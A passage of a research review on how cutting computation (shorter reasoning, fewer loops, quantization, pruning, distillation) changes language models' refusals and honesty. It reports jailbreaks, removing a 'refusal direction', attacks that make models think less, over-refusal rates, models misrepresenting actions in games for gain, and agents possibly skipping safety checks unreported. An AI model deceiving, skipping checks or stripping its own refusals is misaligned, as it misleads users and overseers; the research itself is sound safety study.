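A hard token limit reduces computation whether or not the model knows about it, but a prompt saying that the user needs an answer within a minute doesn't itself limit computation. The model may respond to the prompt by reasoning less, or it may reason for as long as before but treat the urgency as a reason to skip a check or help with a doubtful request. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, a token limit shortens the time for collecting evidence, while stated urgency could lower the threshold for complying.

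Models don't reliably reason less when told to. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* reports an experiment in which five of seven reasoning models kept reasoning despite an instruction not to. Of the two that stopped, one became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and the other did about as well as before. Two models are too few to support a general conclusion. The five failures are more instructive, because an experimenter who relied on the instruction without counting tokens would have compared two conditions in which those models were reasoning.

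Newer models may be better at following such instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its thinking. A model that can control what its reasoning contains may well be able to cut it short too, although the two skills are different.

Users and attackers can also affect how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues developed an attack intended to make a model think less, so a company that pays for extensive reasoning may not always get it. Anthropic suggests wording that developers can use to tell a model to respond directly when in doubt, which also encourages less reasoning, though for a more innocent purpose.

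An experiment on stated deadlines would need to separate the effect of the urgent wording from the effect of shorter reasoning. Researchers could give a model the same requests with and without a deadline, first letting it choose how much to reason and then fixing the number of reasoning tokens by the method that Wu and colleagues used. If the deadline raised harmful compliance even with the tokens fixed, the wording would be responsible, whereas if it did so only when the model could choose, the shorter reasoning would be the cause. For agents, researchers should also record which safety checks were skipped, because the final report might look the same whether or not the agent did them.

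### Which requests gain from reasoning?

Reasoning helps most when the model has to combine several pieces of information to see the danger and has learned to treat that danger as a reason to refuse. It also helps against hostile instructions in documents when the model has a clear rule to ignore them. In both cases, the model can reach a better answer by working through information it already has.

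Longer reasoning does little to improve how models handle plainly harmful requests. Strong models already refuse nearly all of them, and the smaller models that Wu and colleagues tested did no better after 16,000 tokens of reasoning than after 100. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with ambiguous requests either, because it doesn't settle what the rules leave open. When a harmful request is disguised, a model that reasons longer may recognize the disguise or may have more opportunity to accept it, so the effect depends on the disguise and on the model's training.

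More reasoning may also help in long conversations, where harmful intent can emerge over several messages much as it emerges from fragments. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Rereading the whole conversation before each reply might prevent some of these mistakes, but the published results don't compare different amounts of reasoning.

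A service could easily overlook the harm from shorter reasoning because it may affect only a small share of requests. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are explicit and 100 require inference from short fragments, and that the model refuses all the explicit ones at any effort. Based on GPT-OSS-120B's results, switching from medium to low effort would reduce the overall share of safe answers only from 99.1% to 97.2%. But the number of fully harmful answers would roughly triple, from 9 to 28, all in response to requests that did not look dangerous at first.

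## What happens to refusal when computation inside the model is cut?

A limit on reasoning tokens makes a model write less, but each token still takes the same amount of computation. Companies can also reduce the computation per token by skipping part of the model, storing its weights less precisely or replacing it with a smaller model. These cuts could affect refusals more than shorter reasoning does, because whether the model will refuse is often predictable by the first reasoning token, when it has done little more than process the prompt.

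### Models with an adjustable number of loops

An ordinary language model passes each token once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent-depth model, or looped model, passes it through the same block of layers several times and feeds the result of each pass, or loop, into the next:

h₍ₖ₊₁₎ = f(hₖ, x)

Here x is the input, hₖ is the model's internal state after k loops, and f is the shared block. After the last loop, a final layer uses the state to predict the next token. An operator can run fewer loops without changing any weights, and running two instead of four halves the computation per token. This makes looped models unusually well suited to testing whether less computation alone makes decisions worse.

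Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion weights that normally run four loops. They found that Ouro gave fewer harmful answers with more loops, and presented this as an advantage of looping. It also means an operator who runs fewer loops to save time may get a less safe model.

### Refusal at half depth

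Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of refusal in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They tested four Ouro models, including two "Thinking" versions with extra reasoning training, and Huginn-0125, which repeats only its middle layers and averaged 32 loops in training. Each model answered 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and a guard model labelled the answers. A hundred of the harmful prompts had harmless counterparts on the same topics, so the two kinds couldn't be told apart by topic alone.

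With few loops, the models often produced broken text, which a guard model can misclassify as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore dropped every answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences had already appeared or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. At full depth, 92–100% of Ouro's answers to harmful prompts passed this filter. The researchers measured ordinary ability on 120 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

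| Model | Loops | Maths accuracy | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Refusal gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 78.3% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 73.7 |
| | 2 | 70.0% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 |
| | 1 | 43.3% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 82.7 |
| | 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 6.2% | 64.4 |
| | 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% | 17.3% | 13.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 83.4 |
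| | 2 | 78.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 80.1 |
| | 1 | 51.7% | 34.4% | 13.3% | 46.3 |

When limited to two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its maths accuracy but gave real help with about 53 of the harmful prompts, up from 10. It also refused slightly more harmless prompts, so it had become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just more permissive.

Comparing the fivefold rise in harmful compliance with the 11% loss of accuracy is somewhat misleading, because the first is a change in an error rate and the second is a change in a success rate. Maths errors rose too, from 22.5% to 30.8%. The model kept 89% of its full-depth maths accuracy and 78% of its full-depth refusal gap, so refusal still fell faster, but by a smaller margin than the first comparison suggests.

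Refusal did not fall faster than every other ability. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of the same model, cutting the loops from four to two lowered the score on olympiad problems from 71.6% to 59.7%, and on the 2025 AIME, a hard competition for school students, from 46.3% to 25.0%. An operator who checked only grade-school maths might see little reason to worry, but testing harder problems would have clearly shown the decline.

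Azizi and colleagues repeated the safety measurement in three other ways. They capped the model's thinking and forced it to answer, cut all answers to a prompt to the same length, and compared the probabilities the model gave to a complying sentence and a refusing one without generating any text. With two or more loops, the refusal gaps from the original method and the first two alternatives agreed to within 3.5 points. In the probability comparison, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and 70% at two, while the figure for harmless prompts stayed at 76%. The evidence from this comparison was weaker for Ouro-1.4B, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect.

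In the main test, that larger model's harmful compliance also rose only slightly at two loops, from 3.5% to 5.4%, a difference of about five prompts. At one loop it rose to 34.4%, although 96% of the answers were still readable. The released version of Huginn seldom refused, so Azizi and colleagues first gave it safety training. The trained model's harmful compliance also changed little between 32 loops (3.1%) and 8 (4.0%), but it reached 19.4% at 4. Moderate cuts may therefore be harmless, though the point where harm begins differs between models.

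### From recognising harm to refusing

Azizi and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal state. On Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe's AUROC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. The model helped with most harmful requests at one loop, even though its internal state already contained most of the information about harm.

To find what was missing, they subtracted the model's average state on prompts it answered from its average state on prompts it refused. The result is a refusal direction, and moving the state along it should make refusal more or less likely. After one loop, the direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was still quite different from the one at full depth (cosine similarity 0.486, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept more of its refusals, the similarity was 0.842. Azizi and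 colleagues conclude that the early loops detect harm and the later loops connect it to refusal.

They tested this by changing the state directly. At full depth, removing the refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. Adding the direction to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop raised its refusal rate from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. A random direction of the same length did much less to separate the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

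These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but the explanation fits some models better than others. Removing it from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking reduced refusals only from 98% to 75%, so this model must also refuse through some other mechanism. Adding it to the other two models raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts.

The evidence also doesn't establish that the shallow model recognises harm. Azizi and colleagues cut an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, to half its layers, after which it solved under 1% of the maths problems. A probe could still read harmfulness from its state with an AUROC of 0.975. This shows that a trained classifier can use the information, but the rest of the model may be unable to. In the drift-diffusion model, enough evidence for an answer produces that answer, so it leaves out this kind of failure.

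### Jailbreaks at different depths

Extra loops can make a model more vulnerable to optimised jailbreaks. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used three automated methods to attack the two Ouro models that lack the extra reasoning training. The attacks on Ouro-1.4B succeeded 30% of the time at one loop, 49% at two and 61% at four. This rise matches the theory's prediction for misleading evidence, but the model at one loop may also have been too incoherent to carry out the attacker's request. Unlike Azizi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not filter out broken text.

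Simpler jailbreaks gave the opposite result. When Azizi and colleagues asked Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to answer as a character without morals, harmful compliance rose from 72% at four loops to 83% at one.

### Repairs that need no retraining

Ouro has an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop whether the model should stop. The operator sets a threshold for stopping early. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction of the next token, and harm was not part of that criterion. With the threshold set to stop earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones, so harmful requests got almost no extra computation.

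The gate was still useful in one model, Ouro-1.4B. With an average of 1.85 loops, the model had a refusal gap of 70.3 points, nearly the 71.2 it had at full depth before the filter for broken text. A fixed number of loops with the same total computation would have given about 47 points. In the two Thinking models, the gate did about as well as a fixed number of loops.

Azizi and colleagues also simulated choosing the number of loops for each request. A selector given the outcome at every depth achieved a gap of 89.6 points on Ouro-1.4B with an average of only 1.52 loops. Some of this advantage is luck, since the selector could pick the best of four answers to every prompt. A more realistic selector, given only whether each prompt was harmful, used one depth for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. It did little better than a fixed depth, and sometimes worse. Azizi and colleagues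 conclude that the right depth depends on the individual prompt, so a router that predicts harmfulness can't recover the loss.

That conclusion depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If Ouro-1.4B ran four loops on harmful requests and two on harmless ones, the figures in the table imply harmful compliance of 7.9% and over-refusal of 15.1%, practically the same as at full depth. This would take an average of 3.13 loops on the test set, where 57% of prompts were harmful, but only 2.02 if one request in a hundred were harmful. A real router would misjudge some requests, but when harmful requests are that rare, a good one could plausibly save almost half the computation with little loss of safety.

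### Safety training at random depths

Looped models are often trained to predict ordinary text at many depths. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), for example, follows Huginn in choosing a random number of loops for each training step. Safety training usually corrects only the answer after the last loop, so nothing ensures that the model will also refuse when stopped at an earlier one.

Azizi and colleagues trained copies of Ouro-1.4B on the same examples of refusals, ordinary instructions and maths. One copy learned from its last loop only, and another from a randomly chosen loop for each example:

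| Safety training | Loops | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Refusal gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 |
| Last loop | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 53.9 |
| Random loop | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 70.1 |
| None added | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 |
| Last loop | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 11.8 |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 39.9 |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but only random-loop training made the shallow model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At two loops, random-loop training repaired most of the damage but increased over-refusal. At one loop, the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts. At full depth, the model trained with random loops still reached 78.3% accuracy in maths, though the average over three training runs was 75.0%.

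The method worked less well on Huginn. It kept harmful compliance at or below 4% at every depth, but at one loop the refusal gap was only 0.3 points, so the model refused harmful and harmless prompts about equally often. At four or more loops, the gap was smaller than after last-loop training. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the model refusing more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

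Wang and colleagues tried something similar, averaging a training signal from pairs of better and worse answers over all four loops, but this worked no better than using the last loop alone. Their next method, SafeBridge, adds separate adjustments for loops two to four, lets later loops reuse the state from the second, and trains on whether each answer is safe. It lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on Ouro-1.4B from 50.4% to 4.6%. At two loops, however, the model refused 51.6% of the safe prompts in one test, compared with 7.6% before any of this training.

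These results come from models with at most 3.5 billion weights and an architecture that is still rare. According to *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), the other competitive looped model, Nanbeige-4.2-3B, has only two loops and can't exit early. A natural next test would be SenseNova-Loop-9B-Preview, a larger looped model cited in *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026).

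### Lower-precision weights

Quantization is much more common than looping. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 limits it to sixteen possible values, but the chip then loads only about a quarter as much data for each token.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality of the model's text improved or fell by less than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine were among the eleven tested versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The GGUF formats with 5 or more bits changed refusal by less than 3 points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%.

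Refusal can fall much faster than ordinary ability, but it doesn't always fall. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. When Kaya forced the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, 34.8% compared with 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at spotting harm. The third model showed no significant change.

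Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Errors that were shuffled or generated at random had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors tended to reverse the change in behaviour, and doubling them roughly doubled it. The effects therefore came from the specific pattern of rounding errors, and a different 4-bit method can affect the same model differently. This evidence only weakly supports the idea that less computation itself harms refusal, because quantization also changes the weights.

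*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) offers a plausible reason why quantization can harm safety unnoticed. Quantization methods try to reproduce the original model's numbers as closely as possible, but this objective doesn't measure whether the model still refuses. In Kaya's results, for example, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often at half the real rounding error, and a standard check of how well it predicts text would probably have missed the change.

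Quantized models also don't seem to lose refusals for the same reason looped models do. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction in every quantized model tested had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even in models that had lost most of their refusals.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights or whole layers from a trained model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from several small models, and their refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The study then retrained the models to recover their abilities. Before pruning, its Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples restored this behaviour. Retraining without them produced a much more permissive model, which refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. It still told the two kinds of prompt apart about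 as well, with a gap of 44 points between the refusal rates, compared with 46 after retraining with safety examples.

Refusal isn't necessarily the first ability a model loses when layers are removed. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but 63% of its maths accuracy. But only 35% of its answers to harmful prompts were still readable, so few operators would use such a model without retraining it.

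Pruning can even increase refusal when it is designed to. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights associated with unsafe behaviour and raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%, though that increase alone doesn't show better judgement.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made the smaller models, called students, more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on a larger model's answers to protect them against jailbreaks, but the students became easier to jailbreak and worse at reasoning. Distillation doesn't change how much computation a student does per token, so these losses come from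 the training.

### Testing the settings that users get

A safety result for the original model at full depth is weak evidence of how safe a version with fewer loops, bits or layers is. Azizi and colleagues recommend reporting safety at every depth a model may run at, and Kaya recommends comparing each quantized version with its original on the same prompts.

Testing how a cut in computation affects refusal requires a fairly large number of both harmful and harmless prompts. Kaya found that even 8-bit versions, whose overall rates did not change significantly, produced a different verdict on 3–10% of individual prompts. If a developer tried twenty prompts and saw one new harmful answer, the difference could easily be noise.

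OpenAI tested its August 2026 models at the lowest settings, which are a sensible place to start. With loops and precision, however, the setting that uses the least computation is not always the least safe. Wang and colleagues' jailbreaks worked best on Ouro-2.6B at three loops, so testing only at one and four loops would have missed the worst case.

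## Does less reasoning make models less honest?

A model lies when it states something it has good reason to think is false. It can also mislead a user without lying, by getting an answer wrong or by guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know. Less reasoning could affect these failures differently, because a model may need time to work out a hard answer but very little to repeat one it already has. Models choose honesty more often in moral dilemmas when they reason first, but extra reasoning has made some models less likely to admit that a question has no answer.

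### Dilemmas in which honesty costs money

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave language models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate did. You can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers took other dilemmas from an existing collection and added similar costs.

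Each model answered the dilemmas in two ways. In the first, it had to choose immediately, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "A" and "B". In the second, it reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no length limit, before choosing. The six main models had 4 to 30 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The same trained model answered both ways, so differences in training can't explain the results.

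When the models had to choose immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Yuan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model with a setting for how much it thinks. Reasoning made it more honest too, but the low, medium and high settings gave similar results. A company could probably shorten that model's reasoning a good deal without making the model's advice less honest, but removing the reasoning would be riskier.

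When the models answered immediately, they tended to favour whichever option came last. Reasoning weakened this bias, so it increased honesty most when the deceptive option was last. Honesty usually rose when the honest option was last too, so the order of the options explains only part of the gain.

Among the dilemmas where reasoning changed the answer, the instruction to reason was often enough to switch the model to honesty before it had generated any reasoning tokens. A company might be able to keep this part of reasoning's benefit with a well-worded prompt, adding almost no waiting time.

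### Is deception less stable than honesty?

Yuan and colleagues think that honest answers occupy a large, stable region of the model's possible internal states, while deceptive answers occupy smaller regions that are easy to leave. As the model writes, its state moves around and tends to end up in the honest region, whatever the text is about. They think that finding good arguments for honesty is at most part of the reason reasoning helps.

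Their first evidence is that the reasoning often doesn't reveal the decision. They gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning texts by Gemma 3 27B, cut off just before the decision became explicit, and asked it to predict the decision. Half of the texts led to honest decisions and half to deceptive ones. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, even after reading nearly 1,000 words on average.

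Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the reasoning texts that ended in deception and about 3% of those that ended honestly, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, but a rater who tossed a coin would also have predicted deception for half of the honest texts. The texts evidently contained a lot of information about the decision, although nearly half of the deceptive endings came without a recognisable warning. In a further test on the first 1,000 words of texts from three models, the raters correctly predicted 70–81% of deceptive endings and 93–99% of honest ones, though some of those texts already revealed the decision.

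The second piece of evidence is that deceptive answers were easier to overturn. Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, had the models reason again from scratch, and added random noise to the models' internal states while they reasoned. All three changes flipped deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

For repeated reasoning, this asymmetry follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice and is honest 80% of the time. Since both rounds work the same way, "honest, then deceptive" must be as common on average as "deceptive, then honest". If 80 of the 800 honest answers flip, about 80 of the 200 deceptive ones must flip too, which gives flip rates of 10% and 40%. The rarer answer will have the higher flip rate whether or not there is anything special about deception. The same argument roughly applies to rewording, if nothing sets the original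 wording apart from the new ones.

The noise experiment is better evidence, because only one of the two answers had noise added. But when the researchers added noise once, just before an immediate answer, it mostly had no effect. They also moved gradually between the internal states behind two answers of the same kind, checking whether the model favoured that kind of answer all the way. In Gemma 3 12B, every path between honest answers passed, compared with 84% of paths between deceptive ones. In Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 100% and 50%. In the smallest Gemma and Qwen models, all the paths passed unless the researchers added noise. Deception seems to occupy scattered regions in some models, but this can't fully explain why reasoning increases honesty if it also does so in the other models.

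In dilemmas where reasoning switched at least one of a pair of models to honesty, it switched both only 17% of the time, on average across pairs. One would expect more overlap if reasoning worked mainly by uncovering a strong argument for honesty in particular dilemmas, so this further supports the view that the effect depends more on the model than on the dilemma.

### Advising a lie and telling one

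These experiments measured which option a model recommended. A model that advises someone to accept undeserved praise is giving bad advice, but it isn't deceiving the person who asked. Another model might always recommend honesty and still make up a source. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some realism for control and didn't capture what a model would do under stress.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to a hungry child whose parents are strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, partly to protect the child from punishment, and the researchers counted this as deception. The option labelled honest was to say that the child ate it, without mentioning who provided it. In another dilemma, a woman who hides her pregnancy from a hostile community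 counts as deceptive. The rise in honesty may therefore partly reflect a stricter attitude to white lies and privacy, which not everyone would call an improvement.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether 18 models would directly mislead another player in variants of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Before acting, a model could send the other player any message, and it was not told to deceive. Every model misrepresented its actions in some conditions, generally more often when deceiving the other player benefited it. Models that were better at reasoning tended to deceive more.

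This correlation is across different models, so it can't show that giving one model more time would make it lie more. A model that reasons better may just be better at noticing when a false promise would benefit it. Still, the correlation is a good reason not to assume that the results on moral advice also apply to models that can gain by lying. Researchers could test whether more reasoning increases lying by having the same model play these games with different amounts of reasoning.

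### Truthful answers take fewer tokens

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, apparently because a liar has to hold back the true answer and come up with another. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in three reasoning models. Its 210 multiple-choice questions had four options each and covered applying rules, facts about the world, and what someone ought to do. A system prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether an answer is true.

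The models played the first two roles well. As truth-tellers they chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time, and as liars they chose a wrong one 96–98% of the time. The truth-tellers used the fewest reasoning tokens:

| Model | Tokens saved by truth-tellers, compared with liars | Tokens saved by truth-tellers, compared with "bullshitters" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 51.8% |
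| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% | 75.3% |

Gemma did no reasoning in 28% of its answers as a truth-teller and 6% as a liar. Its percentages in the table exclude these answers.

Extracts from the reasoning suggest that the liars used their extra tokens to choose a false answer and to work out what the role required. The models often identified the true answer, ruled it out, and then deliberated over which of the three false ones to give, sometimes looking for the most convincing. Qwen also sometimes considered whether the instruction was a test of its safety training. Morales and colleagues had expected the "bullshitter" to reason least, because that role does not require finding the true answer, but it used about as many tokens as the liar or more. Confusion about an unusual role may therefore account for much of the difference, at least for the "bullshitter", which was told both to ignore the truth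 and to think carefully.

The results fit the idea that these models are honest by default, as if they start close to the honest answer. When a model has the correct answer and no instruction to hide it, giving that answer takes little reasoning. Morales and colleagues make this connection themselves, citing Yuan and colleagues in support.

The experiment doesn't establish that models stay honest when hurried. It varied their instructions and measured how long they reasoned, but it didn't limit their reasoning. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer almost perfectly. On a harder question, the quickest answer may be plausible but wrong, and finding the right one may take a long calculation. Yuan and colleagues found that even where honesty is the default, immediate answers favoured deception in about one dilemma in five.

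The number of reasoning tokens may not be a dependable sign of deception. Morales and colleagues report that in a later version of Taylor and Bergen's study, four models reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their actions without being asked to. But a difficult decision could both lengthen the reasoning and make a lie more likely. Nobody has yet shown that the token count can identify individual lies, and judging by length would wrongly cast suspicion on long reasoning about a hard maths problem.

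A system prompt that tells a model to lie puts it under pressure, but not time pressure. The same is true of MASK, a test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to. A model could resist such prompts and still make careless claims when it has to answer quickly, so a good MASK score doesn't show that the model is honest at a fast setting.

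### People in a hurry

Yuan and colleagues write that, unlike their models, people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. They cite two experiments by the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and his colleagues.

The first study, *Does the truth come naturally?* (Capraro, 2016), recruited 1,013 Americans online. Each participant had to report which of two groups they belonged to. A truthful report earned them and another participant 10 cents each, while a lie earned them 20 cents and the other person 9. Half had to answer within 5 seconds, and the others had to think for at least 30. Under time pressure, 56.7% told the truth, compared with 44.2% of those who had to wait.

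Capraro explains this with the social heuristics hypothesis. People mostly deal with family, friends and colleagues, and being honest with them is beneficial in the long run, so honesty becomes a habit. Someone with time to think can notice that they won't suffer later for lying to a stranger.

The design allowed another explanation, because the screen showed participants their own group number and a person in a hurry might simply have typed it. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, tested this with 1,389 people by showing half of them the other participant's number instead. They also changed the payments so that a lie no longer increased the total, since some people might have seen a larger total as a good reason to lie.

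| Number on the screen | Honest under time pressure | Honest after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 65.5% | 56.8% |
| Other group | 72.5% | 69.7% |

If hurried people had merely copied the number, they would have been less honest in the second row. They weren't, but the 2.8-point difference in that row was not statistically significant. The time limit was also rather soft, since only 8.4% of the hurried participants answered within 5 seconds. The hurried group took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 41.4 in the other condition, so the comparison is between fairly quick answers and slow ones.

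Other experiments found the opposite. In one by Shalvi and colleagues, people rolled a die in private and received more money the higher the number they reported. When they rolled the die only once, those under time pressure were more likely to lie, according to Live Science's *We Lie When Time Is Short and Fibbing Feels Justified*. The researchers proposed that people first follow their self-interest and consider what is socially acceptable only if they have time.

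Capraro points to a difference that could reconcile the two results. In the die experiment, participants knew before the clock started that reporting a six would pay the most. In his game, they learned their group number only on the final screen, so they still had to work out which answer was the profitable lie. Time pressure may make people more honest when it keeps them from working out how to lie profitably, but less honest when they already know how and need time to resist.

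*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019), a larger review, combined 73 experiments with 12,711 people. Relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget. If 40% of people lied in the control condition, about 49% would lie when relying on intuition. Intuition had no significant effect when the victim was a specific person. The review suggests that an impulse not to hurt others may cancel out the selfish impulse.

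Only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure. The rest encouraged intuition in other ways, such as tiring people out, giving them something to memorise, or having them answer in their native language instead of a foreign one. Only 16 involved a specific victim, and the difference between the two kinds of victim was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Results also varied a lot between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single situation.

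The contrast between people and models is therefore weaker than it first appears. Haste makes people more honest in some situations and less honest in others. The tasks also differ, because Capraro's participants could earn real money by lying, while the models recommended a choice in a story and had nothing to gain. A person who has five seconds may not have worked out which answer pays, but a language model has processed the whole prompt, including what would be lost by being honest, before it gives even an immediate answer.

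### Getting facts right and admitting ignorance

Most of the false statements that users receive probably come from the model making a mistake or filling a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, rather than from deception. Reasoning helps the model avoid mistakes on problems it can work through, such as calculations. It should help less with a fact the model never learned, such as someone's date of birth, because the model can't work that out from the prompt. It can then answer honestly only by admitting that it doesn't know.

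*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain when given unanswerable questions. It has more than 35,000 of them from 20 collections. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight or saying it can't tell.

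The researchers made some of the maths questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They then compared two ordinary chat models with the reasoning models that other developers had built from them. When the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training usually concentrates on. They often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem.

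That comparison changes the training as well as the reasoning. A second experiment varied only the amount of reasoning, by stopping the model s1.1 after at most 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. At 100 tokens a second, these limits mean waits of about 5 to 41 seconds. With more reasoning, the model solved more of the answerable problems. It abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable maths problems, and less often on another. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model followed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

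Here less reasoning made models slightly more honest, or at least no less so. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards are the cause. If training rewards only correct answers to solvable problems, a model never learns that refusing to answer can be right, and extra time gives it more opportunity to construct an answer. Tests of another family of models at successive stages of training support this, since the models became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

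The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning texts contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were still confident. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally detect that a problem was unsolvable but fail to say so. Similarly, the shallow looped models complied with harmful requests even though their internal states contained information about harm. In both cases, the model needs a better connection between what it detects and what it does, which more time doesn't necessarily provide.

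As with refusals, a written instruction helped: a system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without causing many unnecessary abstentions. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

Whether longer reasoning reduces false answers overall depends on the share of questions that are answerable. Suppose it raises accuracy on answerable questions from 80% to 90%, with the rest answered wrongly, and lowers abstention on unanswerable ones from 60% to 50%. If 70 of 100 questions are answerable, false answers fall from 26 to 22. If only 30 are, false answers rise from 34 to 38. A benchmark with only answerable questions would show just the improvement.

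AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so as a measure of ability it is now mostly of historical interest. An automated judge decided whether each answer counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But guessing hasn't disappeared, as Claude Fable 5.1's results on factual questions showed. For a current model, it would be useful to compare accuracy and the rate of guessing at every effort setting.

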